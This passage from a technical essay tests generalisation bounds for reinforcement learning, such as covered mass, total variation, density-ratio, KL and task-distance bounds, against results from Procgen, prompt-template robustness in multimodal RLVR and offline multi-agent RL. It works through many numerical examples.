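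*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) gives a starker example. It generated 1,000 levels for each of several games and grouped them by structure. The levels of Solarfox fell into 3 groups, based on the colours of their diamonds, and those of Frogs fell into 19. If each group counts as a task, training on three Solarfox levels, one from each group, is enough to reach M = 1. But J_train measured on those three levels would not be expected to reflect the agent's performance on all the levels in the groups.

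### Trying the bound on Procgen

Procgen is a good place to check the bound, since we know how it generates tasks. The seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. Cobbe and colleagues also made the games deterministic, so once the seed is fixed, the only randomness is in the policy's choices. It is therefore natural to define a task as one seed.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, the first of the Procgen games, and gives its number of seeds as 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. An answer in a Procgen competition's forum thread, *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*, gives the same number for every Procgen game.

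The usual protocol for the hard setting trains on 500 levels. With equally likely seeds,

M = 500/4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00000012.

Xie and colleagues use the first 500 seeds instead of a random 500, which makes no difference to M. Different seeds may produce the same level. This is most likely in the game Maze, whose smallest levels are only 3 by 3. If we count identical levels as one task, M could be noticeably higher for Maze.

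When γ = 0.999 and M is practically zero, Xie and Zhang's penalty, 2 · r_max · (1 − M)/(1 − γ), is about 2,000 times r_max. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes CoinRun's only reward as 10 for reaching the coin, so the best possible score is 10 and the penalty is about 20,000.

Most of that excess comes from the formula's inflated range of returns, but the bound is vacuous even with the true range, G = 10, because its floor, J_train − 10, is never above zero. The other version of the floor, M · J_train, is about a millionth of a point for an agent with a perfect training score.

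For an agent that scores 9 out of 10 in training, the lower bound J_train − (1 − M) · G is positive only when the covered mass M exceeds 0.1, which would take about 430 million training levels. With Xie and Zhang's formula, M would have to exceed 0.9995 for the bound to be positive.

Real agents do far better than these floors. Xie and Zhang trained agents on 500 hard levels with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on the full distribution. Averaged over training, the test score was 4.6 in CoinRun and 0.5 out of a possible 40 in BigFish. They also trained pairs of agents that try to disrupt each other's perception, which raised the scores to about 6.8 in CoinRun and 8.0 in BigFish. Both methods used the same number of levels, so M and the penalty were the same, and coverage does not explain the sixteenfold difference in BigFish.

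A floor of zero is also lower than what an agent scores by pressing buttons at random. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play in eight games alongside agents trained on 200 easy levels.

| Game | Random play on held-out levels | Trained agents on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 |
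| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 |

M is about 0.00000005 in every row. The agents scored eleven times as much as random play in StarPilot and no better than random play in Heist. With longer training, the Heist agents improved to 6.94 on their training levels, but their score on held-out levels did not change.

Keshari's results also show why it matters to run exactly the same policy when measuring J_train and J_all. The 5.93 for Miner comes from agents that sampled actions from the policy's probabilities. When the same agents always took their most probable action, they scored 0.60, below random play.

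### The level-scaling curves

In their Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues tested how many training levels an agent needs to generalize. For each of the 16 games, they built training sets ranging from 100 to 100,000 levels, trained an agent on each for 200 million steps and tested it on held-out levels. Agents overfitted badly to the small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels.

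In many games, once there were enough training levels, adding more also raised the training score. In ordinary supervised learning, a larger training set usually makes the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues think the variety of levels acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help on others.

The earlier CoinRun experiments had a similar result. Agents overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still overfit noticeably at 16,000. The best agents trained with no limit on levels and saw a new level in every episode, about 2 million in total, so even for them M was only about 0.0005. A larger neural network also did better on test levels at every training set size, with no change in M.

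Xie and colleagues point out that their lower bound on J_all improves as the covered mass grows, and write that the curves in the Procgen paper validated this insight. The direction does match, since more levels mean a higher M and the gap shrinks. The sizes don't match at all:

| Training levels | M | Xie and Zhang's penalty in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000002 | 19,999.9995 |
| 500 | 0.00000012 | 19,999.998 |
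| 10,000 | 0.0000023 | 19,999.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.000023 | 19,999.5 |

Increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 reduces the penalty by about 0.002%. If Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents trained on 100,000 levels did just as badly on new levels as agents trained on 100, that would have fitted the bound equally well. The curves therefore aren't evidence for the bound. It is a theorem, so it doesn't need experimental support, but an experiment could show whether M explains how well agents generalise.

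The gap between the curves closes almost entirely because the agents got better at levels they had never seen. By the identity behind the bound, the loss is (1 − M) · (J_train − J_new), where M is the covered mass. The first factor stays within 0.003% of 1 throughout the experiment, so practically all of the change comes from the second. The coverage bound has no term for improvement on unseen levels.

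A more charitable reading takes the covered mass to be the share of visual styles that training included, since all tasks in Xie and colleagues' model are the same game drawn in different styles. With CoinRun's 9,180 combinations of themes, 100 levels would cover about 1% of the styles and 10,000 would cover about 66%, which is much closer to the curves. But Procgen levels also differ in their layouts and enemies, which the model does not allow, and J_train would have to be an average over every layout in each covered style. Xie and colleagues themselves describe the covered mass as fixed by the choice of training levels.

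The number of training levels seems to matter much more than the share of the prior they cover, and some other bounds depend on that number instead of M.

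## When evaluation tasks come from a different distribution

So far, the evaluation tasks have come from p, the same prior as the training tasks. In practice they often come from a different distribution. A company may train a model on its current customers' questions and then sell it to new customers, or a benchmark may contain far more hard problems than ordinary use does. Let q be the evaluation distribution and J_q the policy's expected return over it. We now want to bound J_train − J_q.

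The relevant measure is now q(S), the probability that an evaluation task is in the training set, because the covered mass M depends on p and not on q. M could be 0.99 while q(S) is 0, if the evaluators test only on the uncovered 1%.

### Replacing p with q

The total variation argument for the basic bound works for any two distributions. Writing TV for the total variation distance, we get

J_train − J_q ≤ G · TV(q, training distribution).

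To find the distance, we take every task that is likelier under q than in training and add up the differences. A task outside S has a training probability of 0, so its whole probability under q counts. Together, these tasks contribute 1 − q(S). A task in S contributes only if q(i) exceeds its training probability, p(i)/M. The distance is therefore

(1 − q(S)) + the sum over S of max(0, q(i) − p(i)/M).

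The sum over S measures how far q shifts weight among the covered tasks. If q = p, the sum is zero because p(i) is never more than p(i)/M, and the penalty reduces to the basic (1 − M) · G.

Suppose evaluators test the four-task policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Task | Training distribution | q | Excess of q over training | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
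| B | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Here q(S) = 0.4 and the total variation distance is 0.6, so the guarantee is J_q ≥ 0.8625 − 0.6 = 0.2625. The true value is J_q = 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.50, a drop of 0.3625 from 0.8625. Almost all of this drop comes from the new tasks, because giving A and B equal weight only lowers the average on covered tasks from 0.8625 to 0.85.

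We can get a higher floor if we know the policy's return on each covered task and the probability of that task under q. A and B then contribute exactly 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34 to J_q. Returns are never negative, so J_q is at least 0.34 whatever the policy's returns on C and D.

Exact reweighting helps more when q heavily favours some covered tasks. If q gives the four tasks probabilities of 0.05, 0.75, 0.15 and 0.05, only 20% of evaluation tasks are new, as under p. But B's probability is 0.375 higher than in training, so the total variation distance is 0.2 + 0.375 = 0.575 and the floor is 0.2875. Most of that distance comes from the shift between A and B, whose returns we can measure. Reweighting them exactly raises the floor to 0.645, compared with a true return of 0.705.

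We can estimate q(S) the same way as M, by drawing tasks from q and counting how many are in S. Exact reweighting also requires the probability of each covered task under q. If q is unknown, one option is to train for the worst case over tasks, as methods based on worst-case regret do.

### Density ratios

For a given q, the total variation penalty doesn't depend on how well the policy does in training, but a bound based on density ratios improves as the training return rises. The policy's loss on a task is the highest possible return minus the policy's return, so the loss is between 0 and G. Let C be the largest ratio, over the tasks in S, of a task's probability under q to its probability in training.

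Each covered task is at most C times as likely under q as in training, so the covered tasks contribute at most C times the training loss. Each uncovered task has a loss of at most G. Therefore

expected loss under q ≤ C · (training loss) + (1 − q(S)) · G.

In the main example, the training loss is 1 − 0.8625 = 0.1375. The ratios are 0.2/0.625 = 0.32 for A and 0.2/0.375 = 0.533 for B, so C = 0.533. The expected loss is at most 0.073 + 0.6 = 0.673, which gives J_q ≥ 0.327. This bound is better than the total variation floor of 0.2625 and slightly worse than exact reweighting.

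Renormalisation affects C because the training probability of a covered task is p(i)/M, not p(i). So

C = M · (the largest value of q(i)/p(i) over S).

In the example, the largest ratio q(i)/p(i) is 0.2/0.3 = 0.667, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 0.533. If q = p, every ratio equals M, and the bound becomes M · (training loss) + (1 − M) · G. When the lowest possible return is 0, this is the floor M · J_train from the basic derivation.

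*Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls the version without uncovered tasks a "folklore guarantee". In that version, the test loss is at most κ times the training loss if the density ratio is at most κ everywhere. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses the same kind of condition for programs that predict sequences: each environment's weight at test time must be at most C times its weight in training. These conditions fail if q includes even one uncovered task, because its ratio is infinite, so the bound above has a separate term for uncovered mass.

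The density-ratio bound is usually better when the training loss is small. For the evaluation that favours B, C = 2 and the floor is 1 − (0.275 + 0.2) = 0.525, compared with 0.2875 from total variation. But a single task that is rare in training can make the bound useless. If a task has a probability of 0.001 in training and 0.05 under q, C is at least 50, and 50 times a training loss of 0.1375 is far more than the whole range of returns. The same task adds only 0.049 to the total variation distance. The simplest solution is to choose a cut-off for the ratio and treat every task whose ratio exceeds it as uncovered, which here would add at most 0.05 to the loss.

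### Bounds based on KL divergence

Other bounds use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the difference between the training and evaluation task distributions. For distributions P and Q, D(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P(i)/Q(i)) over tasks i drawn from P. It is zero if the distributions are the same, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves a bound of this type. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a system to adapt to new tasks: it learns shared parameters from n training tasks and uses them to produce a separate policy for each task. With rewards between 0 and 1, Liu's limit on the expected drop in return from the sampled training tasks to the test distribution is 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of three terms:

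- √(2D), where D is the KL divergence of the training distribution from the test distribution.
- √(2I/n), where I is the mutual information between the shared parameters and the training tasks. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
- √(2I′), where I′ is the average mutual information between each task and the policy adapted to it, given the shared parameters.

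When training uses p restricted to S and the test distribution is p, the KL divergence is easy to calculate. Every covered task is 1/M times as likely in training as under p, so the logarithm is the same for all of them and

D(training‖p) = ln(1/M) = −ln M.

At M = 0.8 this is 0.223, so the KL term is √0.446 = 0.668. The basic coverage penalty is 0.2 in the same units, where 1 is the whole range of returns.

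| Covered mass M | Coverage penalty, 1 − M | KL term, √(−2 ln M) | KL term with a sharper constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.142 | 0.071 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.459 | 0.230 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.668 | 0.334 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.177 | 0.589 |

The last column is half the KL term, because the proof allows for twice as much variation in a bounded return as necessary. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded quantities, would remove the factor of 2. Most of the remaining gap comes from the square root. When M is close to 1, −ln M is close to the uncovered mass, 1 − M, so reducing the KL term by a factor of 10 requires reducing that mass by a factor of 100. As published, the bound is vacuous once M falls to about 0.607, where the KL term alone equals the whole range of returns.

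The mutual-information terms can loosen the bound just as much. If the training tasks are A and B in their usual proportions, and the training task can be identified from the adapted policy, the mutual information is 0.66 and the last term is √1.32 = 1.15. The bound would then be vacuous even if the test and training distributions were identical. Liu notes that this term doesn't disappear with infinitely many training tasks, whereas the term for the shared parameters shrinks as n grows. The last term is zero for a policy that doesn't adapt to individual tasks.

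The proof also has a gap. One step treats policies adapted to training tasks as if they had adapted to the test tasks. This makes no difference if the policy doesn't adapt. If it does, the bound still follows as long as adapting to the actual test task works at least as well, on average, as adapting to an unrelated training task.

Liu prefers KL divergence because it can be split into parts. The divergence between two environments is at most the sum of separate terms for their starting states, transitions and rewards, so we can see which kind of change makes the bound worse. Total variation has no similar rule for splitting it up. Splitting the divergence is useful if, for example, a robot's physics changes while its rewards stay the same, but it doesn't help with a restricted prior, where we already know that the distance is 1 − M.

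The divergence in the other direction, D(p‖training), is infinite for every M below 1, even 0.999999, because it averages over tasks drawn from p, and some of those have probability zero in training. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this direction in a bound on success rates over pairs of questions and rewordings. Its proof first shows that training and test success rates differ by at most the total variation distance, which would be 0.2 at M = 0.8. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2). If any test pair is uncovered, this step turns a useful bound into an infinite one.

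The direction Liu uses, D(training‖q), is instead infinite when training includes tasks that the evaluation leaves out. If evaluators test only on A, J_q is the policy's return on A, which we know exactly from training. But D(training‖q) is infinite because B has probability zero under q. Liu gives a separate bound for evaluations on a subset of the training tasks. It implies that adding training tasks with little relation to the target tasks may not help and can even weaken the guarantee.

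For the main example, where q is 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the total variation penalty is 0.6, and neither direction of the KL divergence gives a smaller one. D(training‖q) is 0.948, which gives a penalty of 1.38, or 0.69 with the sharper constant. D(q‖training) is infinite.

### Unseen prompt formats

With language models, the evaluation distribution can change even if the questions stay the same, because users word their prompts differently. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this for models that answer questions about images. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and here an answer earns the reward only if it is both correct and in the requested format. One prompt template might ask for the final answer in a box, while another asks for it on the last line.

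Tang and colleagues consider all the templates that preserve a given question's meaning. In the terms used here, each pair of a question and a template is a task. They prove that a policy's average reward differs between the training and test templates by at most G · η, where η is the total variation distance between the two distributions of templates. The proof is the same as for the general bound above.

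They also show that no smaller penalty would always hold. Suppose 70% of training tasks use one template and 30% use another, while in the test the first template's share falls to 50% and a third template makes up the other 20%. A policy that always earns the highest reward on the two training templates and the lowest on the third loses exactly 0.2 · G. This policy can give identical answers on both training templates, so consistency within the training pool alone can't improve the bound.

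If test wordings vary continuously and the training pool is finite, η can be 1, just as M is 0 for a continuous prior. Like the coverage bound, this bound limits only the drop in reward, which is zero for a model that gives the same wrong answer on every template.

Another result explains why training may fail to produce the right behaviour on a new template. Suppose one test template requires a format that none of the training templates accept, and compare two policies:

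- The format-following policy gives the correct answer in whatever format the prompt requests.
- The fixed-format policy does the same on every template except the new one, where it gives the correct answer in one of the training formats.

Both policies earn the highest possible reward on every training template, so both are optimal in training. On the new template, the format-following policy earns the highest reward and the fixed-format policy earns the lowest, because the software can't find its answer in the expected place. The policies behave identically on all other templates, so if the new template makes up a share m of the test prompts, their average test rewards differ by exactly m · G, where G is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. With m = 0.3 and G = 1, the fixed-format policy would score 30 percentage points lower even though all its answers are correct.

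The fixed-format policy is a more realistic version of the always-left policy from the basic derivation. Tang and colleagues claim only that the training reward does not favor the other policy, not that training tends to produce the fixed-format one. If several new formats are incompatible with training, m is their combined share. Giving partial credit for content regardless of format shrinks the gap, since the fixed-format policy then loses only the part of the reward that depends on format.

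A related weakness of an all-or-nothing reward is that wrong answers and badly formatted ones both score 0. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a fifth are in the right format, independently of whether they are correct. By Tang and colleagues' formula, differences in correctness among well-formatted answers account for only 56% of the variance in reward. This share approaches 100% as the model learns the format.

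Their training method, Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), is meant to address both problems. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 if the software can't find an answer, plus a small bonus based on meaning. It trains the model on five templates. It also searches for small changes to the model's numerical representation of the instruction that lower the reward, then trains the model with those changes applied and penalises it when they change its responses.

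In theory, this kind of consistency limits how much rewards vary within the training pool. If the KL divergence between the model's answers on two templates averages at most ε, the rewards differ by at most G · √(ε/2) on average, which is 0.1 · G for ε = 0.02. The G · η bound still applies to templates outside the pool. Training with PIRL's penalty does not guarantee a small ε, because the penalty is only a practical substitute for the condition in the theorem.

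### Template stress tests

Tang and colleagues tested these ideas on two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared ordinary GRPO on one template, GRPO on five templates ("multi-template GRPO") and PIRL. They trained separate versions on exam, medical and document questions, with three random seeds each. Their stress test drew from up to 15 templates with the same meaning. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from the standard template to the stress test.

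| Benchmark | 7B: GRPO | 7B: multi-template | 7B: PIRL | 8B: GRPO | 8B: multi-template | 8B: PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 (maths and science) | −0.8 | −0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| MathVista (maths) | −4.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −1.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | −1.6 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −1.1 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.8 | −1.1 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
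| PathVQA (pathology) | −6.7 | −2.6 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| GMAI-MMBench (medical) | −2.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| DocVQA (documents) | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Mean | −2.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

The 7B results show a clear problem with training on one template. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model's average change was zero, so GRPO seems to have made it more sensitive to wording. On PathVQA, GRPO raised accuracy from 43.0% to 48.1% on the standard template, but the trained model scored 41.4% in the stress test, slightly below the original model's 42.4%. The loss was less serious on VQA-RAD, where the GRPO model still beat the original by about 5 points in the stress test.

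PIRL had the smallest average drop for both models, but its advantage over multi-template GRPO was only about 1 point for the 7B model and 0.4 for the 8B model. Tang and colleagues treat differences of less than about 1.5 points as inconclusive. PIRL's improvements over ordinary GRPO on MathVista and PathVQA with the 7B model were well above that. On GMAI-MMBench, PIRL had the largest drop of the three methods for both models.

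The ablation, which removes parts of PIRL to see which ones matter, doesn't settle why it works. It uses the average of the three exam benchmarks for the 7B model:

| Training method | Change in the stress test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | −2.3 |
| PIRL without the five templates | −0.9 |
| PIRL without the search for harmful changes | 0.0 |
| Full PIRL | +0.6 |

Removing the search changes the result by 0.6 points, which is within the noise. Tang and colleagues did not test removing the new reward alone. In the main results, multi-template GRPO has an average change of −0.6 points on the same benchmarks, so the reward and the search together may add about 1.2 points, which is also within the noise. The researchers therefore say that the ablation does not show that either is necessary once training uses several templates. They also changed how the algorithm rescales rewards but did not test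 that change separately.

The observed drops are much smaller than the transfer bound allows. If a test used 15 equally likely templates and training used one of them, η would be 14/15 and accuracy could fall by as much as 93 points. If training used five, the limit would be 67 points. The 7B model's average drops were 2.9 and 1.1 points. Training on more templates reduces both the limit and the actual drop, but most of what the models learned evidently carried over to new wordings, as it did to new levels in Procgen.

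Tang and colleagues also varied the number of templates in the test. GRPO's accuracy on the exam benchmarks closest to its training data fell from 49.5% with one template to 47.7% with five or more. We would expect the drop in accuracy to level off if it were proportional to the share of test tasks with unseen templates, because that share rises quickly to 80% with five equally likely templates and slowly after that. Tang and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with their result about unseen formats, but that the result does not predict the curve.

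A broader test changed images, added distracting sentences and converted multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. All the methods, and the original models, lost 47 to 49 points on MathVista and 20 to 23 on DocVQA. These changes can make a question harder or occasionally alter its answer, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

### Familiar tasks, unfamiliar histories

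Even if q(S) = 1, so that every evaluation task was in training, a policy may reach situations that never came up in the training data. The coverage bound still holds if we measure J_train by running the finished policy. But some systems choose and evaluate their policy using an environment model trained on data from a different policy. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyses when a model that is accurate on that data is also accurate for the new policy.

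One example is a single task in which an agent makes a series of left-or-right choices, say 20, and then receives a reward of 0 or 1. The average reward is 0.25 for going left every time and 0.5 for any other sequence. The learned model predicts 0.75 for the all-left sequence and is correct about the rest. If the data come from random choices, the all-left sequence appears about once in a million episodes, so the model's average error is tiny. But an agent that picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward will go left every time and average 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.75.

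There is only one task here, so M = 1 and the coverage penalty is zero. If we took J_train from the learned model, we would wrongly conclude that J_all is at least 0.75. Running the policy would give the correct value of 0.25.

Measuring J_train correctly can still leave regret undetected. In another example, the data come from a policy that always takes a safe action with an average reward of 0.5. An alternative action has an average reward of 0.9, but the model predicts 0.1 for it, so the agent keeps taking the safe action. The model is perfectly accurate on its training data, and the agent's measured return of 0.5 is correct. But that return is 0.4 below the best achievable, so ε is 0.4 in the regret version of the coverage bound, and nothing in the data would reveal it.

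Suwandi measures coverage over complete histories, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. For each pair of a history and a next action, the coverage ratio is the pair's probability when the new policy acts in the target task, divided by its probability in the training data. A high ratio means the new policy relies on predictions backed by little training data.

This ratio is the product of two factors: how many times more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce the actions, and how many times more probable the observations have made the target task than it was under the prior. Suppose 10% of training episodes use the target task, and the old policy makes the new policy's opening move 1% of the time. Right after that move, if the observations have revealed nothing about the task, the ratio is 100. Once they have identified the task, the ratio is 100 × 10 =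 1,000, because only one training episode in a thousand combined that task with that move. Training on the target task more often can reduce the factor of 10, but not the factor of 100.

For returns between 0 and 1, Suwandi proves that the learned model's estimate of a policy's average return, over the training mix of tasks, is wrong by at most

δ + √(0.35 · c · η).

Here η is the model's KL divergence, in bits, from the true mixture of environments on the training data, c is a cut-off we choose, and δ is the probability that the new policy reaches a history whose ratio exceeds c. For this average, the ratio compares the two policies on the same mix of tasks. With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 0.059 = 0.109. As in the density-ratio bound with a cut-off, poorly covered histories add only their probability to the bound, so a rare uncovered history doesn't make it infinite.

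Neither term can be dropped. If the new policy takes an untried action 10% of the time, the estimate can be wrong by 0.1 even when the model makes no errors on its training data. δ is hard to calculate in practice because it depends on the true environments as well as the data.

The most direct way to improve this kind of coverage is to collect some training data with the policy that will be deployed. If that policy controls 10% of training episodes from start to finish, and the mix of tasks stays the same, no history can be more than 10 times as likely in deployment as in training. Adding tasks while keeping the old data-collection policy does not guarantee this limit.

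## Counting similar tasks as covered

The coverage bound assumes a policy could fail completely on any task outside S, even one almost identical to a training task. Training a robot at a friction of 0.500 does not count as covering 0.501, which is why M is 0 for a continuous prior. If we can measure the distance between tasks, we can count those close enough to a task in S as approximately covered. This requires assuming that a policy's return changes gradually with distance.

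### Measuring the distance between two tasks

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare two tasks one state and action at a time. For each state and action, they add

- the difference between the rewards in the two tasks, and
- γ · R_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the two distributions of the next state.

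The transition-and-reward distance is the largest such sum over all states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so γ · R_max/(1 − γ) is the most return a policy can still collect after the current step. The sum therefore limits how much a policy can lose at one step by being in one task instead of the other. The tasks must have the same states, actions and distribution of starting states.

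The smoothness assumption is that, for some constant L, any policy's returns on any two tasks differ by at most L times the distance between the tasks. For the transition-and-reward distance, L = 1/(1 − γ) always works, because the loss can occur at every step and the discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ). For a hand-chosen distance based on task descriptions, such as the difference in friction, L may be much larger or may not exist.

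### The bound in four steps

Suppose the trained policy's regret is at most ε on every training task. This is more demanding than the ε in the regret version of the coverage bound, which only limited an average. Take a test task whose nearest training task is at distance r, and let "best" be the best policy for the test task. Then:

1. Best's return on the test task is at most its return on the nearest training task plus Lr, by smoothness.
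2. Best's return on the nearest training task is at most the highest return that any policy achieves there.
3. That highest return is at most the trained policy's return on the nearest training task plus ε.
4. The trained policy's return on the nearest training task is at most its return on the test task plus Lr, by smoothness again.

Putting these together, the trained policy's regret on the test task satisfies

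regret ≤ ε + 2Lr.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose a task lasts one step and its two actions, left and right, each give a reward of 0.5. In a similar task, left gives 0.6 and right gives 0.4. The distance between the tasks is 0.1 and L is 1. A policy that chooses right in both tasks has no regret in training and a regret of 0.2 = 2Lr on the new task. If we only want a lower bound on the policy's return, step 4 is enough, and the penalty is Lr.

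Small differences between tasks can produce a large penalty when γ is close to 1. Suppose two tasks have R_max = 1 and differ only in how often a robot slips, which is 1% of steps in one and 2% in the other. At γ = 0.9, the distance is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 and L is 10, so the penalty 2Lr is 1.8, compared with a return range of 10. At γ = 0.99, the distance is 0.99 and L is 100, so the penalty is 198. This exceeds the return range of 100, so the bound is vacuous.

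### Combining distance with covered mass

Some test tasks may be far from everything in S. Let c be the share of the evaluation distribution q that lies within r of a training task. Regret is at most ε + 2Lr on those tasks and at most G on the others, so

expected regret ≤ c · (ε + 2Lr) + (1 − c) · G.

With ε = 0.05, L = 1, r = 0.1, c = 0.95 and G = 1, the bound is 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.2875. Distance contributes 0.19, training error 0.0475 and the uncovered tasks 0.05. For a continuous prior, exact coverage would give only the vacuous bound of 1.

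Setting r = 0 gives exact coverage, with c = q(S). A larger r raises c but also raises the penalty on every task that counts as covered. If we know how the distances are distributed, we don't need to choose r. We can apply the bound to each test task using its own distance, cap each result at G, and average the results. If the distances of the covered 95% are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, their average is 0.05 and the limit falls from 0.2875 to 0.1925.

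### How many training tasks this takes

Suppose each task is described by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as friction, mass and wind speed. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference between their corresponding numbers. At r = 0.1, five evenly spaced training tasks cover one dimension, 25 cover two, and each further dimension multiplies the number of tasks needed by five.

Random tasks leave gaps, so we need more of them to cover the space. If we divide the space into boxes with sides of length r, any two tasks in the same box are within r of each other. For a uniform prior, the expected share of boxes with no training task is the expected missing mass from the earlier section, with boxes in place of tasks. Drawing about three times as many tasks as there are boxes brings the covered share to at least 95% on average.

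| Dimensions | Evenly spaced tasks that cover everything | Random tasks sufficient to cover 95% on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29 |
| 2 | 25 | 299 |
| 5 | 3,125 | about 300,000 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | about 30 billion |

Choosing the training tasks carefully can reduce the number needed. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, look for the smallest set of training tasks such that every other task is within a fixed loss of performance from one of them. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard, so they use a greedy method. They design a separate controller for each training task, so the result is a library of controllers instead of one policy. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) picks training tasks one at a time, using estimates of how well a policy would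 do on each candidate and how quickly its performance would fall on other tasks. According to Cho and colleagues, this method assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the distance between tasks, and it was up to 43 times as sample-efficient as training on every task separately or on all of them together.

One can also extrapolate from the training tasks. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) estimates the rewards and transitions of nearby tasks by linear approximation from those of a training task. If the true rewards and transitions curve only gently, the approximation error is at most a constant times the squared distance between the two tasks. The method requires knowing the training task's rewards and transitions and how they change as the task varies slightly.

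### Experiments with teams of agents

Hidaoui and colleagues tested generalisation in four environments where several agents cooperate. In RWARE, robots fetch goods in a warehouse. In SMAX, soldiers fight a computer-controlled team in a simplified version of the game StarCraft. In Connector, agents draw paths across a grid without blocking each other. In LBF, agents collect food that may take several of them to lift. A task is one configuration of an environment, such as a warehouse layout with eight robots.

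The researchers trained neural networks offline, on recordings of agents that had learned each training task by trial and error. Of the three learning algorithms they used, BC-Sable imitates the recorded actions, while Oryx and CQL-Sable also learn from the rewards. The networks then played held-out tasks with no further training. In the table, a score of 1 means the network matched the best average return of an agent trained directly on the held-out task.

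| Environment | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Gain over training on one task | Best held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 8 | 12 | 5.4 times | 0.62 |
| SMAX | 5 | 7 | 3.2 times | 0.89 |
| Connector | 10 | 11 | 2.9 times | 0.85 |
| LBF | 5 | 4 | 1.3 times | 0.80 |

The gains are averages over the three algorithms. Performance usually levelled off before the last task, and CQL-Sable got worse in LBF as the number of tasks grew. The researchers suspect that the LBF recordings contain too much expert play for that algorithm.

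Adding a task also adds data, which could itself explain the gains. An experiment in RWARE tested this by keeping the tasks fixed and increasing the number of recorded runs from 122 to 610 per task. Scores on the training tasks rose, but scores on the held-out tasks levelled off. This is good evidence that, at least in RWARE, the variety of tasks mattered more than the amount of data.

In RWARE, increasing the network from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters also consistently raised both training and held-out scores. The other environments are easier, and their scores stopped improving at smaller network sizes.

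These results agree with the direction of the bound, since more tasks can reduce the distance r to the nearest training task and a larger network can reduce the training error ε. But the experiments do not test the bound, because the researchers did not estimate L, calculate the transition-and-reward distance or compare the bound with the actual regret. In RWARE, training scores fell as the number of tasks grew, while held-out scores rose. The bound allows this if r shrank enough to make up for the larger ε, but it would also have allowed held-out scores to fall.

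For Connector, the bound is vacuous if we use the paper's distance and L = 1/(1 − γ). An agent at the edge of a 39-by-39 grid can't go any further, but an agent at the same coordinates on a 42-by-42 grid can. The next states differ with certainty, so the total variation distance is 1. With the researchers' training discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is then at least 198 times the whole range of returns. This applies to all 11 held-out Connector tasks because their grids are all larger than every training grid.

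Hidaoui and colleagues could not compute the theoretical distance, so they built a substitute, which they call proxy coverage. They describe each task by two numbers, such as the sizes of the two teams in SMAX, and rescale each number to between 0 and 1. Proxy coverage is 1 minus the distance from a held-out task to the nearest training task. It rose in all four environments as they added training tasks, but it could not have fallen, because adding training tasks never increases the distance from a held-out task to the nearest one.

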